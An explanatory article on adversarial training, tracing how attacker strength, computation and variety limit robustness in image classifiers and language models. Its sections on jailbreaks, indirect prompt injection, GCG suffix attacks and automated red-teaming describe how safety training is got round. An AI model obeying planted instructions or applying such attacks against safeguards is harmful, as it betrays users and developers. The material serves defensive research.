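# Adversarial training as a defence: how the strength of the attacker limits the robustness it gives

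## What adversarial training is and where the attacker enters it

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model more robust. Developers search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered or written on purpose to make a model fail, and then train the model to behave correctly on them. The search needs an attacker, which may be a short algorithm, another model or a person, and the training uses only the failures that this attacker finds.

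Researchers showed in 2004 that adversarial examples could defeat the linear classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such examples for neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recounts this history. It also states that the stronger the attacks used to generate the training examples, the more resilient adversarial training makes the model. How far this holds depends on what "stronger" means.

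### An image case and a language case

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. They chose the direction of each shift to raise the classifier's error. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

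Much larger models still have this weakness. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, made barely visible changes to images so that a model would describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. The changes worked 77.1% of the time on average across 10 commercial models, even though the researchers computed the changes without querying those models. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them.

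In text, the alteration can be an ordinary sentence. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used one language model to add irrelevant text to maths problems until a second, cheaper model got them wrong. They then took three additions that would fit any problem (savings advice, a cat fact and a question hinting at a wrong number) and tried them on DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as failed if any of the three additions misled the model. Individually, the hint doubled the errors, the savings advice multiplied them by 1.7, and the cat fact made no difference.

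### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most attackers of language models want more than an incorrect answer. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as advice on making a weapon. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise.

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the injected text, usually to override the developer's instructions to the model. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to reveal a discount code that it was instructed to keep secret. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the text in a web page, file or email that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing instructions to forward the user's mail to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the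 user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

Papers differ in what they call "prompt injection". *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for attacks by an outsider against the user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both direct and indirect attacks, because both break a ranking in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank anything in a retrieved document. The distinction matters for training because a model should decline a jailbreak, but should ignore a planted instruction and finish the user's task. A model that stops work because of a planted instruction has also failed.

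### Threat models, access and success rates

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. Wallace and colleagues define one for GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT-Red's goals include extracting simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting directories. It may alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unprivileged files. It typically knows the user's latest message and the original content of the place where its text will go, and it may query the target a limited number of times. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these limits, and those attacks earn no reward.

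Access is the part of a threat model that varies most between experiments. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's design and weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see what the model returns. Nasr and colleagues divide the black-box case according to whether the attacker also receives the model's numerical scores for possible outputs or only the finished answer. Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access. For example, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a small change to an image, computed using only a model's image-reading component, that led the model to describe a tank as an ambulance. Anyone who knows that a product contains the same public component could try the same image on it. Real attackers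 seldom have full white-box access to a commercial model, but testers assume it to approach the worst case.

A static attack is written in advance and replayed unchanged. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and refined against the defended model. Which kind is used can decide the result of a test. Nasr and colleagues examined two defences that rearrange or mark up the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Static attacks from a benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

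These percentages are attack success rates, the share of test cases in which an attack makes the model fail. The rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets per case. An attack that works one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The combined figure for the maths problems also counts repeated attempts, because the attacker had three chances at each problem, one with each addition.

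### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input from the data D, and y for its correct answer. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may add to the input any change δ from S, the set of permitted changes. For images, S usually allows each pixel value to change by up to a small amount ε.

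The inner step, the maximum, is the attack. It keeps the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change to each input that raises the loss most. The outer step, the minimum, trains the model by adjusting the weights to lower the average loss on the changed inputs. Without the inner step, the formula describes ordinary training.

In practice the two steps alternate. The training program takes a batch of examples, runs the attack against the current weights, and updates the weights on the altered inputs with their correct answers. It then attacks again, because the weights have changed and the old adversarial examples may no longer be the worst ones. Image researchers run the attack in one gradient step or in a series of smaller ones. For language models, S might be every text that could fill one search result, and rewards usually replace the loss. The attacker earns a reward for causing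 a failure, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its task.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown how much the search for harmful changes contributes to adversarial training. Their classifier of handwritten digits misread 89.4% of adversarial examples. After adversarial training, a classifier of the same kind misread 17.9%. Two versions trained instead on random noise of the same maximum size still misread 86.2% and 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they seldom produce examples that exploit the model's weak points.

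If a solution to the formula keeps the loss low even at the true maximum, no permitted change can fool the model on the data in question. This guarantee covers only changes in S, so a model that resists every small change to an image's pixels may still fail when someone rotates the image.

### How it differs from filtering and safety training

Adversarial training changes the model's own weights, whereas a filter is a separate check, often a second model, that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks harmful. Developers can use both, and they can train the filter adversarially too, since attackers can fool it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a filter and the model behind it may fail on the same inputs.

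In ordinary safety training, developers collect harmful requests and change the model's weights by training it, through demonstrations or rewards, to refuse them or answer safely. This lacks the inner step, because nobody searches for the wording on which the current model does worst. The distinction is not sharp, though. Wallace and colleagues count training on prompts from red-teamers (people who attack a model to expose its faults) as adversarial training, and they add that such collections are small enough for a model to overfit to their patterns. A fixed collection is in effect the result of an inner step that somebody carried out once, perhaps against an older model.

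### Why a weak attack makes a model look better than it is

Nobody can try every permitted change to a photograph, let alone every text that might fill a web page. A real attack instead returns one candidate. The loss at that candidate cannot exceed the inner maximum and may fall short of it, so the attack gives only a lower bound.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the shortfall a name. If L(θ) is the true worst-case loss and L̂(θ, f) is the loss measured with a particular attack f, then

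$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

Obscurity always makes a model look more robust than it is, and only a better attack can correct this. More test data will not, although it does make ordinary test error more accurate when chance has made it too high or too low. One defence in their study, which cleaned images before classifying them, kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation but 0% under a stronger one.

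Training adds to the difficulty because the outer step lowers the measured loss and has no access to the true one. It can lower the measured loss by removing a failure, or by changing the weights so that this particular attack no longer finds it. The second usually happens through gradient masking, where the model's gradients mislead attacks that follow them but the failures remain. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, warn of "a false sense of security".

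A classifier with two weights can show the gap. It multiplies each input coordinate by its weight and adds the results. The total is called the margin, and the classifier's answer is correct when the margin is above zero. With weights (2, −1) and input (1, 1), the margin is 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer is correct.

If the threat model allows a change of up to ε = 0.4 in each coordinate, the best attack lowers the first coordinate to 0.6 and raises the second to 1.4. The margin falls from 1 to 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, and the answer flips. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the largest possible drop for a linear model is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.4 × (2 + 1) = 1.2. More inputs add more weights to this sum, which is why an invisible change to each of many thousands of pixels can move an image classifier's output so far.

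Suppose instead that the attacker changes only the first coordinate. It can lower the margin by at most 0.8, to 0.2, so the answer stays correct. A tester who relied on this attacker would call the model robust. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the tester would measure a loss of about 0.60, while the worst-case loss is about 0.80. A training procedure that corrected only the errors this attacker found would leave the weights unchanged.

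### Four senses of a strong attacker

That attacker was weak because it searched badly. An attacker can also be weak because it has too little computation, general ability or variety, and improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others.

Gowal and colleagues call one attack stronger than another if it finds worst-case inputs more often, which better search can do with the same effort. In one of their toy problems, a standard attack starts at a random point and climbs towards higher loss, but from half of all starting points it gets stuck where the classifier is still right. Two starts therefore give it a 75% chance of finding the failure, while an attack that uses its two starts to aim at each wrong answer in turn always finds it. In a million trials with random three-class linear models, the standard attack found 96.16% of the failures, but only 92.39% when only one wrong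 answer was possible. Attacks can push a good classifier to only a few wrong answers, so this kind of search does worse as the model improves. Nie and colleagues report a similar gap on commercial models. When all three attacks were computed on the same three public models, two earlier attacks averaged 36.2% and 44.0%, and theirs averaged 77.1%.

More computation lets an attacker run a given method with more queries, more restarts or for more hours. Attacks on text can need a lot of computation. According to Nasr and colleagues, one standard gradient attack makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The benefit of more computation also depends on how the attacker searches. In an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, success rose with the number of queries, and rose higher when the attacker used each reply to refine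 its next attempt than when it made independent attempts.

General ability is the knowledge, reasoning and command of language that an attacking model or person brings from outside the task. It helps, but it is a poor measure of attacking skill. When prompted for a single attack, the general-purpose GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers on scenarios from a prompt-injection contest, while GPT-Red, which was trained to attack and could query its target, succeeded in far more of them. Rajeev and colleagues tried reasoning models as attackers and found them useless in practice, because their long chains of reasoning filled the context window well before the attack budget ran out.

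Variety, also called coverage, is the number of different kinds of failure an attacker finds. Success rates do not measure it. An attacker that breaks every test case with the same trick scores 100%, yet its examples train the model against only that trick.

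## Choosing the attack to train on: the evidence from image classifiers

Image classifiers supplied the first clear evidence that the results of adversarial training depend on the attack used in it, because researchers can change the attack and leave the rest of the training alone. Most of the experiments use MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). In the usual threat model for CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to ε = 8, also written 8/255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a particular attack.

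### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with which Goodfellow and colleagues altered the panda photograph, computes an adversarial example in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only its sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model, this is the worst permitted change. A neural network's loss is not linear in the input, so the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way once the pixels have moved.

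Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack on which Mądry and colleagues trained their models, takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the permitted range and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has left the range to the nearest limit, and the attack repeats the move and the projection. It is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2.

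A made-up example shows why the extra steps matter. Suppose that the loss depends on only one pixel, and that raising it by d, for d between 0 and 8, gives a loss of d(8 − d). At d = 0 the loss is rising, so FGSM jumps to d = 8, where the loss is zero again. PGD, starting from 0 with steps of 2, reaches a loss of 12 at d = 2 and the maximum of 16 at d = 4, where it stays because the gradient is zero.

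Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, estimate that training against an attack of N steps is typically N times slower than ordinary training.

### Single-step training meets multi-step attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to Inception v3, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch of 32 pictures with adversarial examples, made with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. Adversarial training raised accuracy against this attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point.

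Kurakin and colleagues then ran the same attack in many small steps. The ordinary network classified 0.7% of the pictures correctly and the adversarially trained one 1.5%. Under a second multi-step attack, the adversarially trained network classified 23.2% correctly, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 25.9%. They also tried training on multi-step examples but gained nothing from it, and they suspected that this training needed a much larger network.

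Mądry and colleagues made the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a network ten times wider than a standard one, which they trained in three ways. The table gives its accuracy at ε = 8.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

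The FGSM-trained network resisted FGSM almost perfectly, but under PGD it did worse than a network with no adversarial training. PGD training protected against both attacks but lowered clean accuracy by eight points.

### Label leaking

The FGSM-trained network in the table was more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues had seen this effect on ImageNet and named it label leaking. Their network, trained on FGSM examples, correctly classified 76.6% of clean pictures and 88.7% of attacked ones at ε = 8. FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, and its single step turns that label into a simple, regular pattern in the pixels. The network can learn to infer the label from this pattern.

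In their experiments, label leaking vanished when the attack did not use the true label or when it took several steps. They therefore advised testers to use the model's predicted label instead in single-step attacks. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without true labels and suggests another cause: after single-step training, a move in the attack's direction can lower the loss. On this account, training changes the gradients that the attack follows.

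### Gradient masking and ensemble adversarial training

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that single-step training can end in gradient masking, where the measured loss is close to zero but the true loss curves so sharply near each picture that an attacker can't find a useful direction from one gradient, much as in the d(8 − d) example. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

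Tramèr and colleagues found this gradient masking in the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. The single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average, but they pointed in poor directions. When Tramèr and colleagues added a small random move before the single step, the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random move gave an error rate of 58.3%, so close to the original picture, moving in a random direction helped the attacker more than following the network's own gradient.

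An attacker could do better without access to the network. The adversarially trained network misclassified 36.3% of the examples computed on a different network, Inception v4, compared with 26.6% of the single-step examples computed on the network itself.

In ensemble adversarial training, developers compute some of the adversarial examples on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so training cannot degrade the gradients used to make them. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues picked the source at random from the current network and two or more pretrained ones. They tested the trained networks with 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. The highest error rate across these attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0% for Inception v3, and from 34.5% to 27.0% for a larger network.

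Adding a third pretrained source lowered the Inception v3 figure only to 33.4%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attacks from the model being trained, and that greater diversity added little. But all their sources used the same single-step method, so the experiment varied the networks and not the kind of attack. Multi-step attacks with full access to the model's weights succeeded about as often as before.

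Tramèr and colleagues' larger network placed first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition, in which the attackers could not see the defending models. It averaged 95.3% accuracy over the submitted attacks. The defence that won the final round also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks. Another entry randomly altered pictures before passing them to Tramèr and colleagues' network, and its accuracy never fell below 53.6%.

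### The case for PGD, and Danskin's theorem

PGD can also fail to find the worst permitted change. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, without extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network able to withstand PGD would also withstand the others. They accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

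On MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of size 0.01. The resulting network had 93.2% accuracy against a 40-step attack from one start, and 89.3% against a 100-step attack from 20 starts. Without adversarial training, the same design had 6.4% accuracy against FGSM, a weaker attack. On CIFAR-10, the best figure was the 45.8% in the table, which they called "far from satisfactory".

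Network size also mattered, because an attack can be too strong for a small model to learn from. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

Danskin's theorem explains why training on the attacker's output should work at all. Let φ(θ) stand for the inner maximum of the min-max formula, the worst-case loss on one picture. To lower φ, the training program needs its gradient with respect to the weights. This looks difficult, because the worst change δ* itself shifts whenever the weights change. The theorem states that if L is smooth enough and there is a single worst change δ*, then

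$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The program can find δ*, hold it fixed, and make an ordinary weight update on the altered picture, because for small changes in the weights, the shift in δ* has no first-order effect on the loss.

Real networks do not quite meet these conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds local maxima that may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and that the theorem still applies to the part of S where the local maximum is the highest point. The attacker's strength therefore matters, because an update lowers the worst-case loss only over the region in which the attack found the worst point. If a single-step attack lands on a point that is not even a local maximum, the theorem does not guarantee that the update helps.

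### Cheap attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues nevertheless made single-step training work. They started FGSM from a random point in the permitted range, took a step of 10, and clipped the total change to ε = 8. On CIFAR-10, 12 minutes of this training gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Starting from the unaltered picture instead gave 0.00%. They estimated that the original PGD training by Mądry and colleagues would have taken about 83 hours on the same hardware.

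They concluded that "Defenders don't need strong adversaries during training", but their own results qualify this. With the same general speed-ups, seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.69% robust accuracy. Training with the weak attack gave most, but not all, of that robustness in under a fifth of the time.

Wong and colleagues attributed the success of the random start to the more varied changes it produces. FGSM from the unaltered picture changes each pixel by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never trains on smaller changes. When they increased the step size to 16, which pushes every pixel to the limit again, accuracy under PGD returned to 0.00%.

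In catastrophic overfitting, a network's robust accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses while the network still resists the attack used in training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it with a second single-step attack and describes it as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training images.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the collapse most closely. In one FGSM training run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Along the path from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the network lost about 70% of its robustness,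 but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Minimising the loss would therefore do almost nothing to reverse the change. Even testing with a three-step attack did not reveal the collapse, because measured accuracy under that attack rose to 86%.

The remedies check the network against a stronger attack during training. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD on a small batch and stopped training when it dropped. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes testing every 20 batches and switching temporarily to PGD training whenever the test detects a collapse. Pan added terms to the training loss to keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures close together, and reset the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD fell on held-out pictures.

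None of Pan's runs with this safeguard collapsed. They reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which was the best result for a fast method. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the method beat a multi-step reference by 0.25 points with about half the compute. Training on a fast attack can therefore come close to training on a slow one, provided that the developer still uses the slow one to monitor the run.

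### When more strength stops helping

Beyond a certain point, training against an attack with more steps adds little robustness. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with 10 to 40 steps of size ε/6 and found them about equally robust. Twelve such steps in a constant direction can cross the whole permitted range, so further steps could do little to strengthen the attack. Step size mattered more. With 20 steps, sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks.

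To measure how thoroughly an attack had searched, Wang and colleagues defined a score for the altered picture xᵏ that it had reached:

$$c(x^k) = \max_{x' \in x+S} \big\langle x' - x^k,\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y) \big\rangle$$

The score uses the gradient at xᵏ to estimate how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved to the best permitted point. A score of zero means that, by this estimate, no permitted move would raise the loss. Lower scores at the end of training were associated with more robust networks, whereas the loss on the training examples barely differed between good and bad settings.

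Low scores were less useful early in training. Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the finished network was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout. They concluded that a network can overfit to strong examples before it has learned much else. They then designed a curriculum that moves from easy to hard examples. PGD stops once an example's score falls below a threshold, which declines steadily to zero as training proceeds.

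*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) creates a curriculum in a different way, by stopping PGD as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or a few steps later. Full-strength PGD keeps changing the image after the network has misclassified it, often moving it deep into the region of another class. Examples of different classes then mix, and the network struggles to fit them. With early stopping, the attack grows stronger without a fixed schedule, because PGD needs more steps to fool the network as it improves. The paper reports higher clean accuracy than standard adversarial training and "competitively robust" accuracy under attack, which could still mean a small loss of robustness.

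Neither result supports using a weak attack throughout training, since both methods finish with stronger attacks. A weak start can also last too long. Kurakin and colleagues trained on only clean pictures at first. Delaying adversarial training by 10,000 iterations out of about 150,000 made no significant difference, but longer delays reduced accuracy against large changes by up to 4%.

### Robust overfitting

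Training on a strong attack does not prevent ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and worse on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout. Accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the 100th epoch, when training first switched to smaller weight updates. By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. On ImageNet, with ε = 4, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

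This robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting in that the network still resists PGD on its training images but loses part of its resistance on new ones. Robust overfitting also distorts comparisons between methods. TRADES, which balances clean against robust accuracy and was then among the best methods, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. Rice and colleagues matched this with plain PGD training by choosing the best checkpoint, and found that TRADES fell to 49.4% when training ran to the end. They argued that early stopping could match nearly all the gains credited to newer algorithms.

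Standard remedies such as penalties on large weights did no better than early stopping. The only partial exception was adding unlabelled pictures, which produced more robust networks at some checkpoints but gave erratic results.

### Changes outside the training threat model

The results so far cover only changes of the kind and size used in training. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε, so they drew a new ε at random for each example. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstood changes smaller than its training limit of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that limit.

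Its weights suggest that this is because the first layer had become a set of thresholds, which ignore any change too small to move a pixel across them. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so thresholds work well against small changes but fail against large enough ones. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding the pixels to black or white gives similar robustness without any adversarial training, and that robustness on MNIST does not extend to kinds of attack absent from training.

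Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks against changes limited in total (Euclidean) size, which let the attacker alter a few pixels heavily. They reported good accuracy on MNIST even for changes large enough to confuse a person. This accuracy may overstate the networks' robustness, because a threshold gives no gradient below its cut-off and PGD could have stalled there. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, tests models under three limits on size, on the ground that a single limit can hide the worst failures.

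### RobustBench and the scaling laws

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on its main CIFAR-10 list, published between 2018 and 2024, and 30 on its ImageNet list. A model from the fast training method of Wong and colleagues scores 43.21% on the CIFAR-10 list. *Auto-ART* treats a 2023 model with 70.69% as the state of the art. *Initial Query*, on the website of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, includes a copy of the list from about 2024 that has another model slightly ahead, at 71.07%. Both leading models trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as in the original CIFAR-10 training set.

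Recent papers still report gains from new defences on small networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 points in a combined robustness score for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worked out how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. They found that earlier leading models had used more computation than their robustness required. By balancing model size and data more efficiently, they reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

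Their scaling laws also predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, so more computation alone would not produce perfect robustness. In a small test, they estimated that people's accuracy on the attacked images would level off at about the same point. Some of the attacks stayed within the permitted limit but changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted.

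## Training language models on computed attacks, and how much computation to spend

A developer of an image classifier can compute a new attack on every training picture with a few gradient steps, but finding an attack on a language model can take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train language models on attacks with less computation. They have also measured how much robustness a defender gains from extra computation, and how much of that gain an attacker can undo by using more computation too.

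### Why text is harder to attack than images

A language model splits text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can change a token only by replacing it with another from the model's vocabulary, which usually holds between 30,000 and 150,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 30,000 allows more than 10⁸⁹ different suffixes of 20 tokens.

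The attacker can still use gradients to find promising replacement tokens, because a gradient shows which small shift in an embedding would help and therefore which tokens lie in that direction. But a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the attacker has to run the model on each candidate to see whether it works.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which combines these hints with trial runs. GCG adds a suffix to a harmful request to make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer. At each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on a sample of suffixes that each differ from the current one by one token, and keeps the best. The attack needs white-box access, and the suffixes it finds usually look like gibberish.

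Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate what this costs. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL arithmetic operations. Their version of GCG tries 128 candidates per step, and they count the gradient as three more runs, so the search costs about

$$c \approx (128 + 3) \times 2NL$$

operations per step. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens, this is 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, nearly all of them spent on trying candidates. A full attack takes hundreds of steps. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, report that GCG needed 20 minutes to produce one prompt against a model of this size on an A100, a processor used in data centres.

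### R2D2: a pool of attacks that keeps up with the model

An early experiment in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) avoided this computation by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, without attacking the model as it changed. Mazeika and colleagues describe the results as negative.

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and gradually improves them. For each weight update, it draws eight prompts from the pool and runs five steps of GCG on each against the current weights. It then adjusts the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usefulness. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

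Over 500 updates this adds up to 20,000 GCG steps, the same number as in 40 full attacks of 500 steps each. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours. Computing the 180 prompts from scratch just once would take about 60 processor-hours, and they would soon be out of date.

GCG succeeded with 5.9% of its prompts against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, counting one answer per prompt. The rates for two Llama 2 chat models, which had ordinary safety training, were 31.8% and 30.2%. The R2D2 model was modestly worse at conversation, scoring 6.0 on the MT-Bench test against 6.5 for a comparable model. R2D2 helped less against attacks that did not resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training might need to include several diverse attacks.

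Later tests found that the model had partly learned to recognise the form of its training prompts. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model refused requests phrased as commands, including one for a story, but accepted harmful requests phrased more politely. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports a 90% attack success rate with a prompt structured differently from the training prompts, and 100% after an automated search improved the prompt.

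R2D2 has the same weakness on other models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) applied it to three models with 500 million to 4 billion parameters. The average success rate of seven black-box attacks fell by 38 to 45 percentage points, but the rate for one of them, Crescendo, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation, fell by less than three points on every model. GCG still succeeded 35.7% of the time against the largest model, so the 5.9% does not carry over to every model.

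### Attacking the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues removed the token search. Their attacker adds a small vector δ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request, choosing δ by gradient steps like those of PGD. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to real text, so nobody could type the attack into a chatbot. But embeddings, like pixels, can change by any small amount, and ten gradient steps are enough.

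Let y be a safe refusal, ŷ a harmful answer, and f(y | x) the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The attacker picks the δ that makes ŷ most likely. Training on the attacked request then minimises

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)$$

The first term of the loss rewards the refusal, and the second penalises the harmful answer. The method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a third term for ordinary conversations, as R2D2 does. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations because its loss penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

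One batch took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, and the whole training needed at least 299 times less computation. A δ limited to 5–10% of the typical size of an embedding was enough to make models more robust to attacks in real text. On 40 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against a model trained with CAT and 40% of the time against the R2D2 model. No attack in the main comparison succeeded against Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, after CAPO training, but PAIR still often succeeded against two of the models trained with CAT. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated CAPO training without the attack, the model gained no robustness.

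They also tried one attack step instead of ten. Robustness improved by a similar amount, but the model lost slightly more usefulness. In the image experiments, models trained on single-step attacks had often failed against a multi-step attack.

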